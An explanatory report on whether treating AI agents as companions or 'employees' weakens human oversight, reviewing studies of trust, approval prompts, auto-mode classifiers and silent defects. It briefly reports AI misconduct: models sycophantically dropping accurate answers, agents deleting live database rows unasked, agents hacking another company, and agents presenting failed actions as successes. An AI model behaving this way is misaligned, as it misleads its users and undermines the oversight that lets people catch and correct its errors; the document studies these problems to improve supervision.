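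Excessive agreement, which researchers call sycophancy, persists in newer models. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) reports a UNESCO-backed study in which every model abandoned accurate answers after users pushed back. An operator who enjoys talking to Nova may be tempted to check its work by asking, "You didn't archive anything from a client, did you?" Nova may simply agree, so the transcript would be a much better source than its answer.

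Agreeing with users can also raise their trust, but the effect can depend on how friendly the chatbot is. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that people trusted a model more, and were more willing to use it again, when it took their side in a personal conflict. In a 2025 experiment with 224 people, Yuan Sun and Ting Wang found that agreeing with users raised trust in a less friendly chatbot but lowered trust in a friendly one, apparently because the combination seemed insincere.

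Both of these studies measured trust through people's own reports. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues instead measured reliance by recording whether 404 people agreed with a model's answers to medical questions. When the answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Expressing doubt in the first person is a human-like feature, and here it made people more careful.

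### Weeks of conversation

The effect of an agent's memory on trust is hard to study because memory makes the agent more capable as well as more personal. If Nova remembers that a client uses two email addresses, it will file that client's messages more accurately, and the operator has good reason to trust it more. Remembering the name of the operator's dog doesn't improve the filing. An operator will probably see both kinds of memory within a few weeks, and a questionnaire about overall trust can't separate their effects. An experimenter could separate them by giving every participant an agent that remembers work details and having it bring up personal matters with only half of them.

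People tend to confide in those they like, and confiding in someone also tends to make them like that person more. If the same is true of agents, an operator who tells Nova about a divorce may grow fonder of it, and will also have given it more private information that it could leak. It may be wise to keep such conversations separate from the filing. In the experiments on warm models, sadness in the user's message widened the accuracy gap more than any other emotion or sign of closeness the researchers tested.

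However, people don't always feel closer to a chatbot over time. In a 2021 study by Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis, 118 people talked to a chatbot called Mitsuku seven times over three weeks, and their sense of social connection declined from one conversation to the next. Mitsuku was far less capable than current models, and an agent that can continue a conversation from last week may hold people's interest for longer.

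In 2025, Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week experiment with 981 people, who used ChatGPT by text or voice for different kinds of conversation. People who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more emotionally dependent on it. Trust and attachment seem to go together, but trust may have led to attachment, whereas the second premise is that attachment leads to trust. The experiment was about loneliness and dependence, and it didn't measure whether people who grew attached to the chatbot checked its answers less.

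## Whether people check a personified system less

People who grow attached to a chatbot tend to trust it, but they might still check its work as carefully as before. To find out, an experimenter can give people work that contains mistakes, tell some of them that a personified system produced it, and count the mistakes they catch. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did this with 813 managers in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. On average, managers caught almost exactly as many mistakes when they believed the work came from a named "AI employee" as when they believed it came from an AI tool, and the difference was not statistically significant. Only managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organization charts caught fewer mistakes when they believed the work came from an AI employee, and most summaries of the study lead with that result.

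### An AI employee called ALEX-3

Some companies now give an AI agent a job title and a place on the organization chart, though the underlying technology is often the same as in any other agent. Wiles and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent, "Heath Ledger", that receives a finance department's invoices, matches them to purchase orders and recommends which to pay. It has a job description and monthly performance reviews, but a human manager must approve each payment.

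Emma Wiles of Boston University and three researchers at the Boston Consulting Group's BCG Henderson Institute surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% said their employer listed AI agents on its organization chart. About a week later, in January 2026, the managers who came back had 20 minutes to review five documents with planted errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets.

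The researchers randomly gave each manager one of three accounts of who wrote the drafts, which were identical in all three cases. In the first, the manager had used an AI tool to write them. In the second, the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to the manager and appeared on the department's organization chart. In the third, the author was Alex, a human employee who also reported to the manager.

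The main score, called F1, combines the share of planted errors a manager flagged (*R*) with the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors (*P*):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A manager who flagged every line would catch every error but score badly on *P*, so F1 rewards careful reading more than nervous flagging.

The managers could also ask for someone else to review the documents. The researchers expected most managers to ask if it was free, so they also planned a second version of the question. In that version, managers who asked gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they had caught more than half. Nearly all managers asked when it was free. Finally, the managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and the organization's leaders.

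| Measure | All managers, AI tool | Change with AI employee | Managers with agents on the chart, AI tool | Change with AI employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 41% | −0.3 points | 37% | −7 points |
| F1 | 0.48 | −0.003 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
| Asked for another review at a price | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility the manager accepted | 59% | −1.5 points | 51% | −9 points |
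| Responsibility given to the AI | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

For all managers together, the 95% interval for the change in errors caught runs from about −4 to +4 percentage points. Presenting the AI as an employee is therefore unlikely to have made them miss more than about a tenth of the errors they would otherwise have caught. This fairly precise null result suggests that a name and a job title alone don't make people check much less.

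The experiment is weaker evidence about companions, because it tested a role without the rapport that builds up over months. ALEX-3 had no personality and a name that sounds like a model number, and the managers read about it in a single paragraph.

### Managers who already had agents on the chart

Among managers whose organizations listed agents on their charts, the AI employee story reduced "error catching" by 16%, increased requests for further review by 44%, and shifted responsibility from the manager to the AI, according to the abstract on Wiles's research page, *WORKS IN PROGRESS*. The detailed figures come from a March 2026 draft marked preliminary, so some may change.

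The researchers have a sensible explanation for why the effect appears only there. Calling software an employee may sound like marketing to a manager whose company has no such employees, but be believable to one who sees an agent on the chart every day. They asked about the charts before the experiment, so the stories about ALEX-3 couldn't have influenced the answers. They didn't find the same pattern when they split the managers by daily AI use, company size or whether they worked in the technology industry.

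The subgroup is small, however. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to it, it had about 190 people, a little over 60 per story. A rough 95% interval for the fall in F1 runs from almost nothing to about 0.13. Managers with agents on the chart also differed from the rest in ways the researchers didn't rule out as explanations. For example, they were less senior and twice as likely to say their organization discouraged AI use.

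Splitting the same data several ways also makes a chance finding more likely. If no real difference existed, four independent splits would have about a 19% chance of producing at least one result that passed the usual 5% test. After a correction for four splits, the difference in requests for review (p of about 0.004) would still be significant, but the difference in F1 between the two kinds of company (p of about 0.03) wouldn't. The shifts in responsibility don't reach the 5% level even before a correction. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that these managers passed work on than that they missed more errors.

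Researchers can guard against this problem by registering their analysis in advance. The trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard et al., 2026), lists error detection and requests for review as main outcomes. The public part doesn't mention organization charts, and the full analysis plan is not public. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a newsletter post about the latest version of the paper, Heil (2026) notes that this split was not the primary one the researchers had registered.

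The comparison with human Alex gives limited support to Wiles and colleagues' claim that managers weren't simply reacting to the word "employee". The subgroup did review human Alex's drafts at least as well as the tool's, but the paper's formal test is the same regression with a different baseline, so it produces the same estimate (−0.084) and adds no independent evidence.

Besides personification, the stories also differed in how long the AI had been in use. Managers had "recently started using" the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. A manager might reasonably assume that an agent still in use after six months does decent work. *Delegation and Verification under AI* uses a theoretical model to show how checking less can be rational rather than the result of psychological bias. This explanation fits poorly with the requests for review, though, because managers who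 thought ALEX-3 had proved itself should have wanted fewer second opinions.

### The 16% and the 18%

BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a summary of a *Harvard Business Review* article about the study, says managers identified 18% fewer errors. Heil gives 17% for the latest version of the paper. The 16% in the March draft is the fall in F1, a score that also counts false alarms. The share of errors caught fell 19%, from 37% to 30%. The 17% and 18% may come from a later analysis or a slightly different measure, but neither summary gives the calculation. The estimate is too uncertain for the difference between 16% and 18% to matter.

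More seriously, BCG's summary attributes the 18% to "a study of more than 1,200 managers", which is the size of the whole survey. It doesn't mention that the figure comes from a subgroup or that there was no average effect. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, a report for *Fortune*, likewise presents the subgroup's result as everyone's. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article for MIT, explains both points but calls the 16% a fall in "monitoring intensity". The experiment didn't measure that, since a manager who read every line and missed the errors scored the same as one who barely looked.

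BCG has an interest in the subject because it advises companies on adopting AI, and its summary recommends that they redesign their workflows, which consultants can help with. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues wrote the article. Four of them have ties to BCG's institute, and Wiles is the fifth. The data come from a registered trial with an academic lead author and shouldn't be dismissed, but BCG's interest is a reason to rely on the paper's abstract, which plainly limits the effect to a subgroup.

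### Asking someone else to look

The managers who made the extra requests for review could have been avoiding responsibility or using good judgment. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles describes their attitude as "it's already not my job". But many of those who asked for review needed it. The rules rewarded managers for asking when they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and the subgroup's decisions matched their scores better with ALEX-3 than with the tool, by about 17 percentage points.

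A second reviewer might even make up for the weaker first review. Suppose that every request brings in a colleague who catches 37% of the remaining errors. With the AI tool, the manager catches 37% of the errors and asks for help half of the time, so together they catch

0.37 + 0.63 × 0.50 × 0.37 ≈ 49%.

With ALEX-3, the manager catches only 30% but asks for help 72% of the time, so the total is

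0.30 + 0.70 × 0.72 × 0.37 ≈ 49%.

The company would lose some of the colleague's time but catch as many errors. This is only an illustration, because the experiment ended before anyone did a second review.

The owner of a personal agent usually has no colleague to ask. If Nova's owner reads its drafts less carefully because they feel like Nova's responsibility, no one else reads them more carefully to compensate. The owner could send Nova's commands to an automatic reviewer, as OpenClaw's "auto" mode does, but would have to set that up before growing careless.

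### Why a role or a friendship might weaken checking

Wiles's explanation is that people shift responsibility to the agent. In the HCAMag interview, she compares an AI tool to a spreadsheet. People who make a mistake in a spreadsheet think "I made a mistake", but if they call the spreadsheet Steve, they may come to think that Steve made it. One manager told the researchers that when an agent named Kevin makes an error, colleagues ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

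For this to weaken oversight, people must assign some of the responsibility to the agent, check less carefully because they feel less responsible, and then miss errors. The experiment gives weak support for the first step, and only in the subgroup. The managers also assigned responsibility after finishing their reviews, so those who suspected they had done badly may have blamed ALEX-3 for that reason. For the second step, Wiles and colleagues cite a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which found that people scrutinize information more when they expect someone to evaluate their judgment. The spacecraft experiments support the third, since people who checked less followed more wrong diagnoses. Each step is plausible, but nobody has tested all three together.

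If Wiles is right, personification can weaken checking without raising trust. Managers in the AI employee group were no more confident in signing off the documents, either in the subgroup or overall, which fits this account.

It is less clear that responsibility would shift in the same way at home. Wiles says managers tend to assume their organization wouldn't have assigned them a bad AI employee. Nova's owner installed it, connected the mailbox and chose its personality, so the owner has no employer's judgment to rely on. In that respect the owner is closer to the managers who had used an AI tool themselves. Months of treating Nova as someone with a job could still have the same effect that putting an AI on the org chart seems to have at work, but that is a guess.

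Owners may also check a companion agent less because checking feels like distrusting a partner. People often hesitate to check a friend's work because the friend might be hurt. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), a study of people working in teams with AI, argues that delegating to AI raises fewer interpersonal concerns because people have no relationships or social standing to protect. A companion agent could bring some of those concerns back. For that to reduce checking, the owner would have to feel that they have a relationship with the agent, feel that reading the logs would harm that relationship, and care enough to leave them unread.

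Even strong reluctance might not change much. If guilt made each look at the archive feel twice as burdensome, the best interval between looks in the mailbox example would grow only from two days to about 2.8. This wouldn't apply to someone who couldn't bear to look at all.

The "AI employee" experiment gives this explanation little support. If managers had been afraid of insulting a subordinate, they should have reviewed human Alex's drafts less thoroughly than the tool's, but their average scores were almost identical. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because Alex was fictional and couldn't take offence, and managers expect to review their staff's work. A better test would record how often people open an agent's logs, after half of them have spent a few weeks in friendly conversation with it.

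Owners may also excuse errors as part of the agent's character. When Nova archives a client's invoice, the owner may call Nova "a bit scatterbrained" and move the invoice back without investigating, and so miss the faulty rule about PDF attachments that caused the error. This harms oversight only if the owner neither looks for the cause nor checks more often. An owner who really believed that Nova was scatterbrained might check every day.

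Wiles and colleagues didn't test whether managers would excuse ALEX-3's errors, because the managers never learned which errors it had made. Experiments on whether trust in human-like advisers survives their mistakes come closer, but their results conflict, and they measured trust rather than how closely people checked the advice.

Eye-tracking evidence is just as limited. Iris's name and voice didn't affect how long people looked away. Sato, Chancey and Yamani found a decline in looking, but the agent's characteristics didn't affect it. Both results suggest that familiarity with the automation matters more than its presentation, though neither experiment gave people time to befriend the agent. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) also notes that little is known about why and how ordinary users check what AI produces.

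### Robots that people look after

Attachment may improve oversight. In 2007, Ja-Young Sung and colleagues described how owners of Roomba robot vacuum cleaners named them and changed their homes to suit them, for example by moving furniture or picking up cables. The owners had bought the robots to save work, but they learned where the robots got stuck and did extra work to prevent it.

Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 bomb-disposal specialists in the US military about the robots they sent towards explosives. Some named their robots and felt sad or angry when one was destroyed, but they said these feelings didn't affect their decisions, and they kept sending the robots into danger. Some saw the robot as an extension of themselves and felt that its failures reflected badly on them. These operators were attached to a machine and still took its performance personally, which is the reverse of what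 happened with ALEX-3.

An owner who is fond of Nova might behave like them. The owner might notice sooner when Nova's tone changed, tidy the client list to make its job easier, and feel embarrassed in front of a client when it failed. The owner of a nameless background agent might not think about it for weeks. People usually stop giving reliable automation their attention, so anything that makes them enjoy giving it could be valuable.

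Some management writers recommend treating agents like staff. *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026) recommends giving agents defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation. *To Scale AI Agents Successfully, Think of Them Like Team Members* (Telang, Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) recommends a defined identity and limited authority for each agent. This is good advice, and a new employee usually gets less access and more supervision than a new app. But the advice concerns the controls that come with employment, and in the ALEX-3 study the managers received no review standards, although ALEX-3 had a name and a place on the chart. Wiles and colleagues recommend minimum standards for important reviews and a human owner for every agent. Matthew Kropp, one of the BCG researchers, told *Fortune* that they don't object to companies naming their AI systems.

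The robots are an imperfect model for Nova because their failures are easy to see. A vacuum cleaner stuck under a sofa stops moving, and its owner can look at the floor to tell whether it did its job, so caring about the robot and checking its work are almost the same activity. Nova, however, can archive a client's invoice and then send a cheerful message about a tidy inbox. The owner can read that message with affection and still not find out what happened to the invoice.

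People who are actively involved can also miss this kind of error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents whose work had hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected results, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. This suggests that the extra attention people give a companion will help only if some of it goes to evidence that would expose the defect, though the study wasn't about attachment.

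In the survey by Wiles and colleagues, 66% of managers with agents on the organization chart said they reviewed AI content more thoroughly, compared with 59% of other managers. In the experiment, these managers caught slightly fewer errors than the others even when the drafts came from the AI tool, although that difference was not statistically significant. An owner who says "I keep a close eye on Nova" may be sincere but misjudge how closely.

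Attachment therefore seems most likely to help owners notice failures that show up in conversation, such as an agent that suddenly becomes curt or forgets a project. It should help least with a wrong action that the agent reports as a success. An owner could use the affection to make checking part of the routine. For example, they could ask Nova each evening for links to the ten emails it was least confident about, then open them. That would still miss mistakes the agent was confident about, so the list should also include a few random emails.

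### Predicting what an agent will do

Thinking of agents as human-like could also help people supervise them. Goedecke (2026) argues in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* that this is the better way to predict their behaviour, because language models learn from human writing and their developers then train them to have a personality. Goedecke points to OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face, where some agents divided up the work, sacrificed themselves for the group or refused to cooperate. This would have been less surprising to someone who expected the agents to act like humans than to someone who expected them to act like ordinary computer programs.

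Goedecke doesn't claim that agents are conscious. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting something's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. A chess program's move is easier to understand as an attempt to protect its king than as a long series of multiplications. Similarly, an owner who thinks of Nova as eager to please might expect it to agree with a leading question, and so avoid asking one.

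This seems right for some failures. But Goedecke explains behaviour that has already happened, which is easier than predicting it, and human comparisons can also mislead. An agent can fail in ways that a human assistant probably wouldn't. It might write excellent letters but file every PDF as a receipt for a week, break a promise to ask before deleting anything because a conversation got too long, or behave very differently overnight because of a model update. These are some of the failures that an owner most needs to expect. A fair test would show people a week of an agent's transcripts, encourage half of them to think of it as a person, and ask everyone which of the next 20 tasks it will get wrong.

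Samsonov (2026), in *Assigning agency to AI means surrendering your own*, argues that people who regard Claude as a colleague stop thinking critically about its work. When someone questions a document, its supposed author replies, "I don't know, Claude wrote it." By then the document may have passed through several people who each assumed that somebody had checked it. Samsonov's example is a military analyst who used AI to write a report and didn't check its false claim about nuclear material on a ship. The example doesn't show that thinking of the AI as a colleague caused this failure, since people also copy errors from spreadsheets, which they don't regard as colleagues.

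Responding to a related complaint, Goedecke argues that human-like language doesn't excuse anyone. If interns at OpenAI had hacked another company, OpenAI would still be responsible, and nobody would need to deny that interns are human. That is correct as a matter of ethics, but people may still *feel* less responsible, and the managers with agents on their charts are some evidence that they do.

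The two positions are compatible if people can use human-like descriptions to predict what a system will do and still keep responsibility for themselves. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) separates two features of language that usually occur together. One is verbs associated with people, such as "crafting" a text. The other is whether the AI is described as acting or as a tool that someone uses. The stories about ALEX-3 changed the second feature, from "you used an AI tool" to "ALEX-3 … has drafted". If that change caused the shift in responsibility, Nova's owner could keep the name and the personality but make a habit of saying "I used Nova to sort the mail" instead of "Nova sorted the mail". This would be easy to try, though no experiment has shown that it makes anyone open the archive.

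## How well people supervise AI agents

The managers in the ALEX-3 study caught only about 41% of the planted errors even when they believed an ordinary AI tool had written the drafts. Treating an agent as a friend can only reduce supervision that people would otherwise provide, so it matters how well they supervise agents they don't think of as friends. Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents in large numbers. Their agents edit code and run commands instead of filing email, but ask for permission in much the same way as OpenClaw.

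### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on approval prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment made for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text of the prompt was different, so approving it did no harm.

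Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic also tried the same commands on "auto mode", in which a classifier, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. The classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, blocked 89% of the commands.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
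| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers blocked about 15% of the commands the classifier caught, but only 5% of the 116 it missed. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of those misses. Some commands probably look less dangerous than others to both people and software, so a second reviewer adds less than the simple formula for oversight quality implies.

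Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like a vigilance decrement or a habit of clicking "approve". But each tester was shown only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start. Planting several dangerous commands in each session would show whether the same person blocks fewer over time, although testers would probably become suspicious after the first.

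The testers also had nothing at stake. Someone who realizes that the machine is disposable might reasonably approve a command that would wipe it, while the owner of a real mailbox has more reason to read a command before approving it. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. Having nothing at stake seems likely to matter more. If so, 13.6% is too low for people working on their own files, but the experiment can't show by how much.

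Anthropic published these results to justify a new default setting, and the company has an interest in agents that run longer without interruption. The comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for. It found serious harm, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This makes it less likely that the experiment's result was due only to the laboratory setting. But users chose their own mode, and people who choose auto mode may give their agents different work.

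People can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people without software backgrounds, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions exceeded the user's request, for example by reading private information. People who approved or rejected each action blocked about 60% of these seven.

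Yan's participants had several advantages. They answered only 18 prompts, should have refused more than a third of them, and had just practised on examples. The prompts also described each action without technical jargon. Nova's operator deals with email rather than shell commands, so the prompts may be as readable as Yan's. But bad actions will be much rarer, and people tend to overlook rare targets.

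If operators of ordinary agents block only 14% of dangerous commands, treating an agent as a friend can lower that rate by at most 14 percentage points. If they block 60%, the rate can fall much further. Companionship may therefore weaken supervision more among careful operators than among people who already approve everything.

### Prompts, plans and standing permissions

According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and the company suspects that many users click by reflex. The approval rate alone doesn't establish that, because if one command in a hundred is bad, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99% of commands.

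Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are evidently willing to say no. Part of the difference between plans and commands is that people reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another approach. Plans are also much easier to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorizes whatever code the file contains. The paper analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, in 31 the prompt was uninformative, and some involved both.

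Many Claude Code users no longer see most permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% whose rules allow nearly as much, such as permission to run any Python code. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. These users have almost no chance of catching a bad command at the prompt, however carefully they would have read it.

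In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Just under half (47.7%) said they read them carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are in surveys, so the true figures are probably worse. Salerno and colleagues warn software makers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may be tired. OpenClaw's "allow always" button does this, since one tap by a tired user can become a standing permission.

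In the same survey, 58.9% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. People who run personal agents often grant that access on the first day.

Being careful about an agent's output doesn't seem to make people careful about its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. Chance could easily explain that difference. So an operator who edits every letter Nova drafts may still approve a request to read the password file without looking closely.

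Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were *more* likely to approve actions without close review (70%, against 43% of those who knew of none). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, though heavy users may hear more horror stories in ways the adjustment missed. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that frightening stories make operators careful, and it fits the spacecraft experiments, in which a warning had much less effect than experiencing a failure.

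### Approving less, interrupting more

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does between receiving a request and next stopping.

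These figures may show complacency, with people no longer checking because nothing has gone wrong so far. Anthropic favors a different explanation, that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for moments when they need to step in. If so, full automatic approval is a sensible choice by people who have learned what deserves their attention.

The rise in interruptions is some evidence that users monitor their agents, since someone who isn't watching can't interrupt. But it may partly reflect a change in how people object. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by rejecting the prompt. Once approval is automatic, the user has to interrupt instead. Determining whether experienced users object more often overall would require adding rejections and interruptions together.

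People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with safety. Anthropic classified 32% of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or a correction, and 17% as responses to Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they intervened when an agent misunderstood the task, and only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Some of that gap must be because misunderstandings are more common. But misunderstandings are also harder to miss, because they can waste hours of the user's time, while a single harmful command can run in a second.

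The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns proceed without intervening. This would not be a problem if the agent did those turns well, and Anthropic has some evidence that less intervention can accompany better work. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

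Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who grant agents more autonomy compensate in other ways, which gives some support to the complacency interpretation. Greater autonomy was associated with more frequent approval without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons, and with greater use of a safeguard in none of 110. The data are self-reports from a single point in time, so they can't show how anyone's behavior changed.

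Both readings probably explain part of the behaviour. Experienced users seem to watch whether the work is going in the right direction and pay less attention to individual actions. Nobody has measured whether they catch more or fewer harmful actions this way. That would require planting harmful actions in the sessions of new and experienced users. The monitoring reading also applies poorly to a personal agent. Programmers can interrupt Claude Code because they are usually at the keyboard, but Nova's half-hourly checks run while its operator is asleep.

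### Work that looks finished

An operator who checks an agent's work may still miss the error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, each of the 36 participants used a coding agent to write six short Python functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one function correctly, one with a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and one with a silent defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality, and they could run their own tests, read the code or question the agent.

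Participants fixed 27.8% of the silent defects in the first round. After seeing the results of their first three solutions, they fixed 51.4% in the second round. The table shows how far they got with these tasks.

| Stage reached | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than the compulsory check | 92% | 91% |
| Tested something relevant to the task | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 42% | 57% |
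| Recognized the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed it, by any route | 28% | 51% |

Nearly everyone did some extra checking in both rounds, so few of the misses happened because people didn't check at all. In one task, the agent wrote a function that added up a member's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the error, and neither did a sensible test with a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should have been zero. The participant had to think of that test, run it and notice that the answer was wrong. A few people produced output that showed the error but didn't recognize it.

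Participants were highly confident (4 or 5 out of 5) in 79% of the cases they got wrong. Learning their first-round results barely reduced their confidence, even though it seems to have improved their checking. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence. People who caught one silent defect and missed the other usually reported checking more thoroughly in the case they caught. Operators may therefore find it more useful to ask themselves whether they checked as carefully as usual than whether they are sure the work is right.

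They also spent an average of 10.8 minutes on each defect they fixed and 5.8 on each of the others, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, but skill in Python did. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. If this carries over to bookkeeping, an accountant who installed Nova last week might judge its work better than a hobbyist who has run agents for a year but never kept accounts.

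A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. Participants fixed 50% of silent defects (12 of 24) when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, and 9% (1 of 11) when one correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second group included only six people, and across all the tasks, participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%), so this is weak evidence at most that the effect fades quickly. In the spacecraft experiments, experiencing one real failure still helped people three faults later.

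### What an overseer needs

Agents usually come with a stop button, but a person has to know when to press it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that to intervene usefully, overseers need to know what the system can and can't do, observe enough of what it is doing, and have real control over what it may do. In their view, builders tend to provide intervention buttons and some control settings, but neglect knowledge and observation because those are harder to design for.

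Their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows how much knowledge this can take. Researchers there asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to be close to the true average, so the answer fell within the accepted range and passed. The team found the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

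Nova could do something similar by filing a month of receipts under the wrong clients while still getting the total right. An operator who compared only the total with the bank statement would not notice.

It is rarely practical for operators to read everything their agents write. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a team of five agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper. Reading that much to verify one answer could take as much work as looking up the birthplaces directly.

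One of the biologists had found a quicker way to check the analysis. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so he plotted the position of both and looked at whether the lines rose and fell in opposition. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. Nova's operator could do a similar check by listing the archived emails from addresses in the client file. The list should normally be empty, and looking at it takes ten seconds and doesn't depend on Nova's account of its own work.

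Such a cue can also miss errors. The biologists also had to look out for labels that were off by one video frame, because one programming language counts from zero and another from one, and a plot with this error can still look plausible. The laboratory team tested agents for a living, so its members were looking for failures that an ordinary user would have no reason to suspect.

Passi and Singh conclude that builders and the organizations that deploy agents should share the work of oversight with users. That is reasonable advice for a laboratory, but the owner of a personal agent both deploys and uses it, and can only hope that the builder does its part.

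### Does overseeing make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents erodes the abilities it requires, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's "ironies of automation" to agents, and to critical judgment as well as practical skill. The overseer is left with mostly routine approval requests, which people learn to answer quickly and without much thought.

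AI agents add a second mechanism for complacency that older machines didn't have, because developers train and evaluate models partly on how users respond. If tired overseers approve whatever comes with a confident summary, and developers count those approvals as success, training will favour confident summaries. These are easier to skim, so the next overseer looks even less closely. Developers who want correct work can cause this unintentionally by measuring approval instead.

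The training mechanism is relevant to people with companion agents because an agent's pleasant manner can also win approval for work that doesn't deserve it. But Mitchell and colleagues present the mechanism only as a possibility, and it would be weaker where developers check approvals against an independent measure of quality.

Much of their evidence for a loss of ability concerns people who use AI to write or think for them, including a study that measured reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. This doesn't show that people who supervise agents for a year catch fewer errors at the end. The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment happened within a session, and a night's sleep might undo it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people got considerably better at catching silent defects in the second round, just after learning how they had done in the first. People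 who click through approval prompts usually don't get that feedback. Overseeing without feedback may well degrade the overseer, but the slogan is too strong as a claim about overseeing in general.

Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first point is good, but the second is hard to reconcile with the behavior of Claude Code's experienced users, who did change how they supervise, whether or not the change was an improvement.

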